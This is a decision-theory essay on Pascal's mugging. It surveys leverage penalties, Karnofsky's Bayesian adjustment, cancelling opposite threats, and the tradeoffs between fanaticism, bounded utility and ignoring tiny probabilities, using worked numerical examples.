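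The leverage penalty has support beyond its power to block the mugger, because the limit of 100/n follows from counting. But the count only applies to someone who regards herself, before looking at any evidence, as a random member of everyone who exists. Yudkowsky also gives a practical reason, that expected utilities do not converge without some such penalty. This can be defended by analogy with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. We can't justify Occam's razor from experience without assuming it, but we adopt it because we could not learn anything otherwise. Perhaps we may likewise adopt a leverage penalty because we could not decide anything otherwise. But the two can conflict. Occam's razor favours the dark-energy equations because they are simple and fit the data, while the leverage penalty rules them out. Yudkowsky called his combined penalty the best idea he had,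 and described the problem as "semi-open", which he later edited to "wide-open".

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to base the prior on experience. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he objects to ranking charities by rough estimates of the good they do, and he starts with customer reviews. The website BeerAdvocate treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would therefore get 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would get 4.70. The adjusted score stays closer to the average when there is less evidence for a high score.

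For charities, and for muggers, Karnofsky replaces the number of reviews with a margin of error. Suppose the values of the actions open to you follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. Someone estimates that one action has a value of X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is e. Bayes' rule then gives the action an expected value of

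X · s² / (s² + e²)

If the estimate is precise, e is small and the result is close to X. The mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky sets the error equal to X:

X · s² / (s² + X²)

The expected value rises with X until X equals s, where it peaks at s/2, and then falls. With s = 1, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Past the peak, the mugger makes his offer less attractive every time he raises it. Karnofsky contrasts this with the apparently cautious assumption that the mugger is 99.99 per cent likely to be wrong, which gives an expected value of 0.0001X and so puts no limit on what he can gain by raising X.

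The protection comes from the shape of the bell curve, which makes the mugger's promised payoff extremely improbable before his claim is considered. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that a normal prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10²² times less likely than the mean itself. At 100 standard deviations, the factor is more than 10²¹⁰⁰. The mugger's claim is hardly evidence in this model. When the error equals X, the claim favours a true value of X over a true value of 0 by a factor of only about 1.65, whatever X is.

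A prior with a heavier tail, meaning one in which extreme values are less rare, can give the opposite result. Suppose the chance that an action's value exceeds x falls only as 1/√x. If the error still equals X, the adjusted value grows roughly as √X, and the mugger can get whatever he wants by raising X. This prior's tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, so anyone who holds it has trouble with expected values even without a mugger.

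Milder priors can also fail. Karnofsky suggested that his analysis extends to log-normal distributions, where the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Suppose the prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and the error in the estimate is also a factor of ten. A claim of 10¹⁸ then has an adjusted value of about four billion, and larger claims have higher adjusted values. The adjusted value has a ceiling if the error factor grows as large as the claim itself, but that result depends on this assumption about the error as well as on the prior.

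In the comments under the GiveWell post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but thought a log-normal distribution was wrong for the mugger. Karnofsky replied that he found it a more reasonable approximation than Ord did, and that most of his arguments didn't depend on it. That may well be true of his advice on charities, where few estimates are off by a factor of 10¹⁸. But in the mugger's case, the assumed distribution and error determine whether he gets paid.

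Karnofsky says that his prior comes from life experience, which would give it better independent support than one devised to defeat muggers. But a person's experience mostly covers the middle of the distribution. Someone who has seen the results of 10,000 actions has a fair idea of how actions usually turn out and what a one-in-1,000 success looks like. She has no data on one-in-10²² successes, and a bell curve and a heavy-tailed curve can both fit what she has seen. Karnofsky acknowledges part of this difficulty when he says that people can reasonably disagree about which actions to use for comparison, and that he trusts his intuitive prior more than any he could write down. The intuition that 3^^^3 lives is out of the question may be sound, but it is the same intuition that made Pascal's payment look foolish in the first place.

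### What the demand reveals

The mugger chose his number to get a wallet, whereas Karnofsky's formula treats it as an honest but inaccurate measurement. Someone who can create a quadrillion happy days could presumably create 10 livres, so the mugger's demand for the wallet is evidence against his claim.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of people who falsely claim magical powers go on to ask for money, while only one in 1,000 of those who really have them would. When the man in the alley asks for the wallet, the odds that he is genuine fall by a factor of 900. They fall again when he doesn't offer a demonstration. A real Operator could easily double the coins in Pascal's pocket and would then almost certainly get the wallet, whereas a fraud has to make excuses. Bostrom's mugger has also just tried to rob Pascal, which is another reason to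 doubt him.

These are excellent reasons for doubt, based on what everyone knows about swindlers, but they don't stop escalation. A being who can create 10¹⁸ happy days has as little need for the wallet as one who can create 10³⁰, so the demand lowers our credence in both claims by about the same factor, and the mugger can make up for that by promising more days. He can also supply a motive. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he appears in the sky and explains that his people have long debated expected utility and that he wants to show a video of the encounter at his next decision theory conference.

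Pascal could also treat the number of days promised as evidence. Let h(n) be the chance that a genuine Operator would promise n days, and f(n) the chance that a fraud would. Hearing n multiplies the odds that the speaker is genuine by h(n)/f(n). This ratio may well fall as n grows, because frauds who know that Pascal maximises expected utility have a reason to name huge numbers, while a genuine Operator would name what he meant to deliver. To make Pascal safe, the ratio must eventually fall at least as fast as 1/n. He can't learn from experience whether it does, even if he knows a lot about how frauds choose their numbers, because he has never met a genuine Operator.

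### Planning for one's own mistakes

Pascal might also doubt his own probability estimates. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people who maximise expected utility, and Pascal decides to make a plan now for any muggers he meets tomorrow and to bind himself to it. He expects to judge tomorrow's muggers by how they look, and he knows that he may judge badly. The difference between one in 10¹⁶ and one in 10¹⁹ can decide whether an offer is worth taking, and people are notoriously bad at estimating such small probabilities.

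In the simplest version, there are two equally common types of mugger. Given their appearance, High muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest and Low muggers have a 10⁻²⁰ probability. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so whichever type he thinks he has met, the actual probability of honesty is the average of the two, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger hears Pascal's estimate and offers enough days that handing over the wallet appears to bring a 50 per cent return.

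| Pascal's judgement | Days offered | Expected value by his estimate | Expected value by his plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (10⁻¹⁶) | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Low (10⁻²⁰) | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | about 7,500 |

The wallet is worth 1, so Pascal should, oddly, plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. This is because an unusually low estimate of a mugger's honesty is more likely to be too low than too high, and the mugger has enlarged his offer to offset the low estimate.

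Pascal objects that if he knows his impressions are worthless, he should ignore them and keep to the average. Arnauld agrees, but answers that Pascal's actual impressions are worth something, so Pascal should let them influence him somewhat and may misjudge how much.

Arnauld's second model allows for this by measuring probabilities in log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p / (1 − p). For tiny probabilities this is almost exactly the exponent, so 10⁻¹⁶ becomes −16. Pascal expects the true figure for a mugger to follow a bell curve centred on −16 with a standard deviation of 2, which makes him about 95 per cent sure that the probability lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². The errors in his estimates also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3. Russell calculates that if Pascal estimates a probability of 10⁻¹², he should plan to divide it by 225. He would then refuse an offer that seemed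 to be worth 100 times as much as his wallet but accept one that seemed to be worth 1,000 times as much. If he estimates 10⁻²⁰, he should multiply it by about 1,500, so he should accept an offer even if it seemed to be worth only a thousandth of his wallet.

The figure of 225 looks too favourable to Pascal. Combining an estimate of −12 with the prior gives a new bell curve centred on about −14.8, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The median probability is almost 600 times lower than Pascal's estimate. But expected value depends on the average probability, and on this scale a few high possibilities pull the average about 1,500 times above the median. The average is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², slightly higher than Pascal's estimate, so Pascal should still accept the offer of a 100-fold return. The same calculation raises an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ by a factor of about 900,000. It still lowers the highest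 estimates, but it lowers an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ by a factor of only about nine, compared with about 5,000 in Russell's calculation. The plan is therefore as strange as Russell says, and it protects Pascal less than Russell's figures suggest.

Pascal has good reason to plan for mistakes even without a mugger, since he is likely to misjudge small probabilities. Arnauld also recommends such planning to people choosing between well-understood charities and speculative ones, where nobody is raising the stakes to exploit them. Against a mugger, it only changes how large an offer must be to work, because the plan multiplies whatever estimate Pascal announces by some finite factor. Arnauld admits that some offers will always be extreme enough for Pascal to accept.

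## Do opposite threats cancel out?

So far Pascal has considered only what he might gain by paying. Expected utility also includes what he might gain by refusing, and for every being who would reward him for handing over the wallet, he can imagine another who would reward him for keeping it. If he thinks the two are equally likely and their rewards equally large, they add the same amount to the expected utility of paying and of refusing. The only remaining difference is the wallet, so he should keep it. This reply works without lowering his credence in the mugger's promise, however large the promised reward, as long as the opposite reward is equally large.

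### From many gods to many muggers

The reply predates the mugging and began as an objection to Pascal's Wager, with its infinite reward for believers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Cargile (1966), in *Pascal's Wager*, showed how easily one can add possible gods by suggesting that, for each real number x, there might be a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity.

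Rival gods who reward only their own followers don't help an unbeliever, since every religion still offers a chance of salvation and unbelief offers none. For the threats to cancel out, some possible god must reward unbelief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Martin's "perverse master" (1983), who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If the rewards are infinite, any non-zero credence in such a god gives unbelief infinite expected utility too, so the two choices tie.

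Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, thinks this tie comes too easily. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, only one of them white. One lottery ticket wins if you draw a black marble and the other wins if you draw the white one. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet anyone would choose the first. Duncan therefore replaces the infinite reward with H, a finite number as large as you like. Believing then beats not believing if and only if

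p_C − p_S > f / H

where p_C is the credence in a god who saves only Christians, p_S is the credence in a god who saves only sceptics, and f is a modest number that sums up the worldly costs and benefits. Because H is so large, f / H is almost zero, and practically any advantage in credence settles the matter.

Hiller and Hasan raise this objection within the mugging story. As Pascal reaches for his wallet, a Mysterious Stranger asks the mugger to imagine that Pascal refuses and that one of the mugger's associates then gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing. The mugger calls this outlandish. Pascal points out that nobody is supposed to give zero probability to something possible, and the mugger finds that he can't put a lower limit on the odds of such windfalls either.

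Pascal then works out how the mugger's trick worked. A possibility is "decision-theoretically salient" to someone once she has included it in her calculation, either individually or as part of a long series. The mugger made the remote rewards for paying salient but left out the remote rewards for refusing. Hiller and Hasan say you may set aside a newly salient possibility if you realise that a symmetrical one you had overlooked cancels it. You may also set aside a whole series, such as the Boss's associates, if you can match it one to one with a symmetrical series on the other side.

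They argue that this reasoning does not justify ignoring ordinary small risks, because those risks lack the symmetry. One car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a slight chance of making it better, but the harm is more likely, so Pascal counts it. The mugger objects that you can divide any large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out ten seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or ten seconds and two quadrillionths, and each of these is extremely improbable. Pascal steps back, because doing so lowers the chance of every one of them and no equal and opposite risk cancels that benefit.

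This is a good distinction, because it depends on what Pascal's choice changes and not on how small the probabilities are. It also makes the whole reply conditional, since the Stranger admits that maybe Pascal should take the offer if the remote outcomes on the two sides differ in total value. One of the Stranger's own examples shows how easily they could differ. The wallet might grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he takes it home, or in Pascal's sink if Pascal keeps it. The Stranger treats the two flights as equally likely, for all anyone can tell, but the mugger answers that Pascal's sink is probably bigger, which would make a landing there more likely.

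### How exact the balance has to be

With stakes this large, a slightly bigger sink could determine the decision. Yudkowsky had already made this objection in his original post. He wrote that infinite rewards are "featureless and blank", so it is easy to argue that they cancel. Finite rewards have definite sizes and probabilities, and unless these match exactly, even a tiny difference will dominate the decision.

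Let p be Pascal's credence that paying will bring him a reward of S happy days, q his credence that refusing will bring him the same reward, and c the value of the wallet. Then

EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = (p − q) × S − c

so he should pay whenever p − q is greater than c / S. This is Duncan's condition with a wallet in place of worldly pleasures. Suppose that p is 10⁻¹⁶ and that q is smaller by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻²², and if the stake is 10³⁰ days,

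10⁻²² × 10³⁰ = 10⁸

Cancellation leaves only a millionth of the original expected gain of 10¹⁴ days, but that is still worth 100 million times as much as the wallet. Pascal would keep his wallet only if the two credences agreed to within one part in 10¹⁴. If the mugger added ten zeros to the stake, they would have to agree to within one part in 10²⁴.

Suppose instead that q is larger than p by one part in a million. Pascal now keeps his wallet because refusing is ahead by 100 million days. This reasoning is bizarre, because it would also have him turn down a thousand certain happy days if paying were the only way to get them. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky was forcing the difference to be positive. Yudkowsky replied that a negative difference causes the same problem.

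Cancellation protects Pascal at every stake only if (p − q) × S never exceeds c, so p − q must shrink at least as fast as S grows. Keeping the two credences within a fixed percentage of each other isn't enough, because if p × S grows without limit, so does any fixed percentage of it, however small.

Rough cancellation helps if p × S already has a ceiling. The trusting man's credence in a promise of n days is 5/n, so he expects to gain five days by paying. If he also gives a credence of 4.5/n to an equal reward for refusing, his expected gain from paying falls to half a day and he keeps his wallet. This works because his credence already falls as fast as the stake rises. If Pascal's credence falls more slowly, rough cancellation only means that the mugger has to name a larger number.

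Small differences in wording can therefore matter a great deal. *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, a defence of the many-gods objection, reports that atheists and agnostics usually see "no more" reason, or "hardly any more", to accept the Christian God than to accept any of countless rivals. In most disputes the difference between these two claims wouldn't matter. In the alley it does, because if there is even slightly more reason to believe the mugger's threat than the opposite one, a large enough threat makes handing over the wallet the choice with higher expected utility.

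### Could the credences be exactly equal?

One argument for equality is that Pascal has no evidence favouring either side, so he should be indifferent between them. Hiller and Hasan, who argue along these lines, allow that some of the remote possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but say that Pascal, in his position, has no reason to give either set a higher total value.

Having no reason to think two numbers differ is weaker than having a reason to think they are equal, and a reason to think they differ usually turns up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how defenders of Pascal's Wager have had little trouble finding reasons to favour one god over the rest. Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because no tradition backs them. Lycan and Schlesinger argue that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest kind of god, and so the most probable, because perfection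 implies all the other attributes. You may find these arguments weak, but a weak argument is enough if it only has to move a credence by one part in a million.

Pascal also can't apply indifference to all of Cargile's gods without giving each a credence of zero. If infinitely many gods or muggers each had the same positive credence, however small, their credences would add up to more than one. He can still pair each god who rewards payment with one who rewards refusal, but then he needs a reason to think the two are equally likely.

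In the simplest such pair, typing QWERTYUIOP either saves the universe or destroys it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the two outcomes are equally likely as far as anyone knows, because there is no evidence either way. Yudkowsky replied that these are different scenarios, and asked what probabilities a machine would calculate if nobody had decided beforehand that they should be equal. The ideal reasoner, whose credence halves with every extra bit of description, would consider one scenario twice as probable as the other if its description were a single bit shorter. Another commenter suggested that having the thought could itself count as evidence, since whoever runs the simulation might have put it there.

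Perhaps Pascal's credences aren't precise enough for such comparisons. Duncan defends a modest version of the many-gods objection on this ground. He thinks the New Testament is at most extremely weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians, but no scripture at all supports a god who saves only sceptics. On the other hand, he finds it less preposterous that a good god would withhold evidence and reward people for respecting the lack of it than that he would withhold it and reward them for believing anyway. Duncan thinks both gods are extremely unlikely, and he doubts that people can weigh these considerations finely enough to detect a difference of, say, 0.001 per cent. He concludes that we can't judge which god is more likely and that the Wager is indeterminate.

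If the same is true of the muggers, Pascal might say only that p − q lies between −10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻¹⁸. With a stake of 10³⁰ days, the advantage of paying then lies between −10¹² and 10¹² days, so neither act is better across the whole range. This releases him from the obligation to pay, which is all that Duncan needs against a Wager that is supposed to make belief mandatory. But it doesn't give him a reason to refuse, and the same indeterminacy would spread to everything else he does. The walker who was one unit better off for taking her umbrella can also imagine beings who reward or punish umbrellas. If that adds a range of a trillion units on either side, she can no longer say that taking the umbrella is better.

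She could escape by being vague about how likely the two kinds of being are while remaining certain that they are equally likely. The remote stakes would then cancel for every credence she might settle on, and the umbrella would again be the better choice. But they cancel only because she is certain the two are equally likely, and her vagueness gives her no reason to be certain of that. A more radical option is to have no credence at all, because even assigning a probability of one half implies evidence she doesn't have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this option to Pascal's own remark that reason can decide nothing here. It is the same refusal to give odds that Pascal has already found hard to justify.

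The mugger objects to equality because he has given his word. He says the associates' windfalls are idle speculation, whereas he is standing in the alley making a promise. One of Yudkowsky's commenters similarly argued that people keep their word more often than chance. Another answered that if the speaker has powers from outside the simulation, what we know about people may not apply to him, and if he doesn't, he has opened the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit. A third found it implausible that the threat was no evidence at all, but thought it might be weak enough evidence to make the problem much less serious. Yudkowsky replied that no evidence could be that weak.

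Bayes' rule supports him on this point. The promise favours paying if a being who would reward payment is more likely to say "pay me and I will reward you" than a being who would reward refusal. Suppose the first is one per cent more likely to say it, since the second would have to be setting some kind of test. If Pascal's two credences started out equal at 10⁻¹⁶, they now differ by about 10⁻¹⁸, and at a stake of 10³⁰ days, paying is better by about a trillion days in expectation.

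Hiller and Hasan deny that the promise helps the mugger, since his demand for a wallet is itself evidence against his powers. They conclude that bliss from paying is no more likely than bliss from refusing. The demand is a sound reason to doubt the mugger, but it gives no reason to doubt a silent being who rewards refusal, since that being has not asked for a wallet. So q may be larger than p, in which case Pascal would refuse for the sake of an enormous imaginary reward. The evidence could favor either action, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two probabilities were exactly equal.

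### Why two infinite sums don't subtract to zero

Pascal has to consider more than one pair of muggers. Suppose that infinitely many possible beings might reward him for paying, and that each adds one happy day to the expected value of doing so. Infinitely many others might reward him for refusing, and each of them adds one day to that side. Both totals are infinite. It is tempting to say that they cancel because they are the same, but infinity minus infinity is undefined, and the order in which Pascal does the sum shows why. If he takes one being from each side in turn, he gets

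1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

which never rises above one or falls below zero. If he takes two rewarders of payment for each rewarder of refusal, he gets

1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + …

which grows past every finite number. Taking them the other way round, two rewarders of refusal for each rewarder of payment, makes the total fall without limit. Each method counts every being exactly once.

The rule that Pascal may set a series aside if he can match it one to one with another faces a difficulty, because the result depends on how he matches them. He can match the first rewarder of refusal with the first rewarder of payment, the second with the second, and so on, leaving none over. He can also match the first with the second, the second with the fourth and the third with the sixth, which leaves infinitely many rewarders of payment unmatched. Hiller and Hasan can fairly reply that only the first matching pairs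 each story with its mirror image. But to rely on this, Pascal needs a reason to let mirror images determine the order of addition, and even then the members of every pair have to be equally likely. If they aren't, what remains after each pair is added forms another series, which may also diverge.

Some decision theorists avoid infinite totals by comparing acts directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule, developed by Hájek, Nover and Colyvan among others, that works out how much better one act is than another in each possible state of the world and then takes the expected value of these differences. If two acts have the same infinite prospects except that one pays a dollar more in every state, the rule ranks that one higher. The rule doesn't help Pascal, because his two kinds of being exist in different states. Paying is hugely better in one state and refusing is hugely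 better in another, so the expected difference is the same sum of positive and negative terms as before. De Blanc's theorem describes the same kind of failure, since it leaves expected utility undefined for a large class of agents whose utility has no limit in either direction.

### A second bidder

The opposing muggers so far have been imaginary, so they couldn't respond to the real one. Duncan considers Hájek's worry that religious sects with finite heavens might fall into a "never-ending bidding war", each claiming that its own god pays more. He answers that H was meant only to express that salvation is incomparably good, not to give an exact quantity of bliss. This answer doesn't apply to a mugger who names a number of days, because he does mean an exact quantity.

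Suppose the second stranger, who says Pascal will lose happy days if he pays, stays to hear the mugger's reply. Pascal gives each speaker's claim a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, whatever figure they name. Each new figure replaces that speaker's previous one, and the wallet is worth one happy day.

| Speaker | Latest claim | Expected value of paying minus refusing | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugger | 10¹⁸ days gained by paying | 99 | Pay |
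| Second stranger | 10²⁰ days lost by paying | −9,901 | Refuse |
| Mugger | 10²² days gained by paying | 989,999 | Pay |
| Second stranger | 10²⁴ days lost by paying | −99,000,001 | Refuse |

Let a be the mugger's latest figure and b the second stranger's, with p and q Pascal's credences in them. The mugger regains the lead by naming any a greater than (q × b + c) / p, and the second stranger regains it by naming any b greater than (p × a − c) / q. As long as p and q stay above some fixed positive level, each can always name a large enough figure, so the better act keeps changing for as long as they keep answering each other.

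Unequal credences don't settle the contest, because either stranger can make up for any fixed difference by raising the stakes. If Pascal finds the second stranger a million times less believable than the mugger, she can multiply her figure by a million. Imaginary muggers can't adjust their stakes, so a difference of one part in a million could decide the matter.

If Pascal has to act at once, he knows to do whatever the last speaker wanted. A deadline therefore lets whoever speaks last before it decide what he does. Without a deadline, he might try to judge the contest as a whole, but there is no final pair of bids to compare. He could stop listening, but then the moment he stops would determine who wins. Bidders who have to pay for their bids may stop on their own, but these two only have to talk.

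The contest can also end if Pascal's credence falls fast enough as the bids rise. Suppose that p × a can never exceed some ceiling A, while q × b has no ceiling. The second stranger can then name a figure that outweighs A, and Pascal keeps his wallet. If only the mugger's side lacks a ceiling, Pascal pays. If the ceilings are A and B, he ends up paying when A − B is greater than the value of the wallet and refusing when it is less. (If A − B exactly equals the wallet's value and neither speaker can quite reach the ceiling, the lead can keep changing forever by ever smaller margins.) For example, credences of 5/a and 3/b give ceilings of five days and three days. The difference of two days is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal pays, whatever figures the two of them name.

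So the lead changes without end only if both products grow without limit, apart from that one exact tie. Baumann (2009) thinks that even one such product is rare. He suggests that Pascal's credence might always be low enough to keep its product with the promised value below 1, the value of the wallet, citing ordinary experience with stockbrokers and used car dealers. If he is right about the mugger, the second stranger is unnecessary, because Pascal would already refuse. But car dealers make modest promises, so we learn little from them about how fast credence should fall between 10²² days and 10²⁴.

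Equal and opposite threats cancel in the choice between paying and refusing, but they leave Pascal worse off whichever he chooses. Suppose the mugger threatens to take 10¹⁸ happy days from him if he refuses, and the second stranger threatens to take 10¹⁸ if he pays. If Pascal gives each threat a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, his expected loss is 100 days if he refuses and 101 if he pays, counting the wallet as one day. He should therefore refuse, but he is 100 days worse off in expectation than if he had stayed at home. If he could escape both threats by jumping over a wall and spending 50 days in bed with a broken leg, he should jump. If both threats rise to 10³⁰ days, he should still refuse rather than pay, but he should now be willing to give up 10¹⁴ days, far more than a human lifetime, to escape.

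## Should one pay, ignore tiny chances, or put a limit on utility?

Every reply so far is meant to change what Pascal believes, either by lowering his credence in large promises or by setting opposite promises against each other. He could instead change how he decides, by limiting how much any outcome can be worth to him or by ignoring chances below a certain size. Or he could accept the argument and pay. All of these positions have serious defenders and unwelcome consequences, which are easiest to see in a story where nobody lies about the odds.

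### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After an hour, the man has made 50,000 trades.

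| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | just under 0.5 | 5 × 10⁶⁹² |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Each trade looks worth taking because it makes the payoff ten times larger and its probability only a thousandth smaller. But by accepting them all, the man has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Yudkowsky's "lifespan dilemma" is similar: each offer promises a vastly longer life but slightly lowers the chance of getting it.

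If the man is right to accept every offer, he is a fanatic. Fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, is the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good. If he should stop somewhere, he is timid: at that point, no increase in the payoff would make up for a tiny drop in its probability. He could also hold that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, in which case "better than" is not transitive. If he prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge him for going back to it and then make the same 50,000 offers again.

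A version with threats replaces happy years with years of suffering. The fanatic then accepts many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of enough more years of it, so he gives in to a large enough threat.

Fanaticism alone doesn't oblige Pascal to pay the mugger. It implies only that, for any fixed probability, some payoff is large enough to make the gamble worth taking. If his credence in the mugger's promises falls as fast as the promises grow, he can accept fanaticism and still refuse to pay. He can't use that defence against the devil, because he knows the odds of the devil's offers.

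### A limit on utility

Suppose that nothing can be worth more than B Utils to Pascal. If his credence in the mugger's promise is p, paying can't bring him an expected gain of more than p × B, so he refuses every promise once p × B is less than the value of his wallet. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and a wallet worth 1 Util, the mugger can only succeed if B is above 10¹⁶. Pascal might, for example, value n happy days at

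u(n) = 10⁶ × n / (n + 10⁶)

The first day is then worth almost exactly 1 Util, a million days are worth half a million Utils, and no number of days is worth a million. A promise of 10¹⁸ days has an expected value of about 10⁻¹⁰ Utils, and a larger promise barely raises it. A more believable mugger could still succeed. If Pascal thought the promise had a one in 100,000 chance of being kept, he would pay for any promise above about 111,000 days, but he would never give up anything worth more than 10 Utils.

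The limit also means that the possible rewards for paying and refusing only have to cancel roughly. If the rewards are equal and Pascal's credences in them differ by less than one in a million, the difference in expected utility is less than the value of his wallet.

Disliking risk doesn't protect Pascal from the mugger if utility has no limit. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person gives a chance p of a prize a smaller weight, r(p). If r(p) is p², for example, Pascal treats 10⁻¹⁶ as 10⁻³², but the mugger can still win him over by offering 10³³ days. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the same happens with any r(p) that stays above zero.

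The best argument for a limit comes from the axioms behind expected utility. The axiom of continuity requires that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is worse than B. Let A be the St Petersburg game with its doubling prizes paid in utility, let B be keeping the wallet, and let C be losing it for nothing. If utility has no limit, the game has infinite expected utility, and so does any gamble that gives some chance of playing it. No gamble between A and C is then worse than keeping the wallet, which violates the axiom. If utility has a limit, the prizes can't keep doubling, so the game's expected utility is finite and this violation doesn't arise.

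Unlimited utility also makes Pascal exploitable. Suppose he holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game and can swap it for an equally good ticket to a separate game. If he plays the first game and wins 1,024 Utils, he would give up another 10 Utils to swap his winnings for the unplayed ticket. He would do the same after any other win. He therefore knows in advance that he will give up Utils for a swap that he now considers worthless.

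According to Beckstead and Thomas, every fanatic faces a problem like this, with or without expected utility. For any payoff x₀, fanaticism guarantees a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for sure, a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for sure, and so on. A single gamble with a 1/2ⁿ chance of each xₙ is at least as good as the 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ on its own, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for sure. This is true for every n, so the gamble is better than every prize it could pay. The fanatic has to deny either that a gamble which never turns out worse than another is at least as good, or that anything better than every possible result of a gamble is better than the gamble itself.

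The game theorist Robert Aumann had a more intuitive objection to unlimited utility. It implies that for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would make it reasonable to stake a long and happy life. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, finds this convincing but proposes instead to give the long and happy life an infinite utility that nothing exceeds, so that no prize could justify gambling it away. But this would make Pascal easier to rob, since the mugger would only need to promise him a long and happy life, and any positive credence in that promise would be enough reason to pay.

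### The price of a limit

Vast further benefits add little utility near the limit. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring someone extremely close to her limit, and she has to choose between two bets on a fair coin. One gives her 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas observe that she may have to choose the first, because the extra second of misery can matter more to her than the difference between 10¹⁰ and 10⁸⁰ happy years.

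To resist threats, she needs a lower limit on utility rather than an upper one. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even less plausible, since additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. It also makes her willing to gamble with disasters. If 10¹⁰ years of misery are almost as bad as anything can be, she would accept a coin flip that either extends the misery to 10⁸⁰ years or adds one happy second.

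A limit also makes choices depend on things they can't affect. Suppose a donor values n good lives by the formula above, and can create either a million lives for sure or ten million with a probability of 0.3. If no other lives exist, the sure million is worth 500,000 Utils and the gamble about 273,000, so she should take the sure million. But if a billion good lives already exist in a distant galaxy that she can neither see nor influence, total value is already close to the limit. The sure million then adds about 1 Util and the gamble about 3, so she should gamble.

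This dependence can even lead her to favor tiny chances again. Beckstead and Thomas describe a Utopia whose historians record an equally happy past but can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide its suffering. If the records are true, the total value of the world is near its limit, and modest benefits to everyone alive add almost nothing. It may then be better to choose an act that helps only a few people, and only if the records are false.

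Finally, the limit only works if Pascal is certain of it. Suppose he is 99.9 per cent confident in a theory of value with a limit of a million Utils, and gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to a theory without one. If he weights the two by his confidence, his utility is

0.999 × u₁ + 0.001 × u₂

where u₁ has a limit and u₂ doesn't, so the sum doesn't either. The mugger can win the wallet by promising a little over 10¹⁹ days. Beckstead and Thomas show that something similar happens whenever a person handles uncertainty about values by expected utility and prefers whatever all her theories agree is better. One escape is to follow only the theory she finds most likely, which means ignoring the others even when it is barely ahead of them.

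### Ignoring tiny chances

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have revived the idea, now known as probability discounting or Nicolausian discounting. If Pascal ignores anything less likely than one in a billion, he will ignore a promise with a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, however large, and an equally incredible threat from a second stranger. He can still value each happy day as much as the last.

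As *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) explains it, Smith argues that people with limited time can't give an exact probability to every outcome, so any decision rule must tolerate small errors. Smith concludes that since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we should also be allowed to ignore outcomes whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below ε, we may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on until we may ignore everything.

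Smith seems to prefer a version in which the margin varies. When there are only finitely many outcomes, the margin can be smaller than the probability of the least likely one. That version doesn't help Pascal with the mugger, because he would have to count the mugger's promise.

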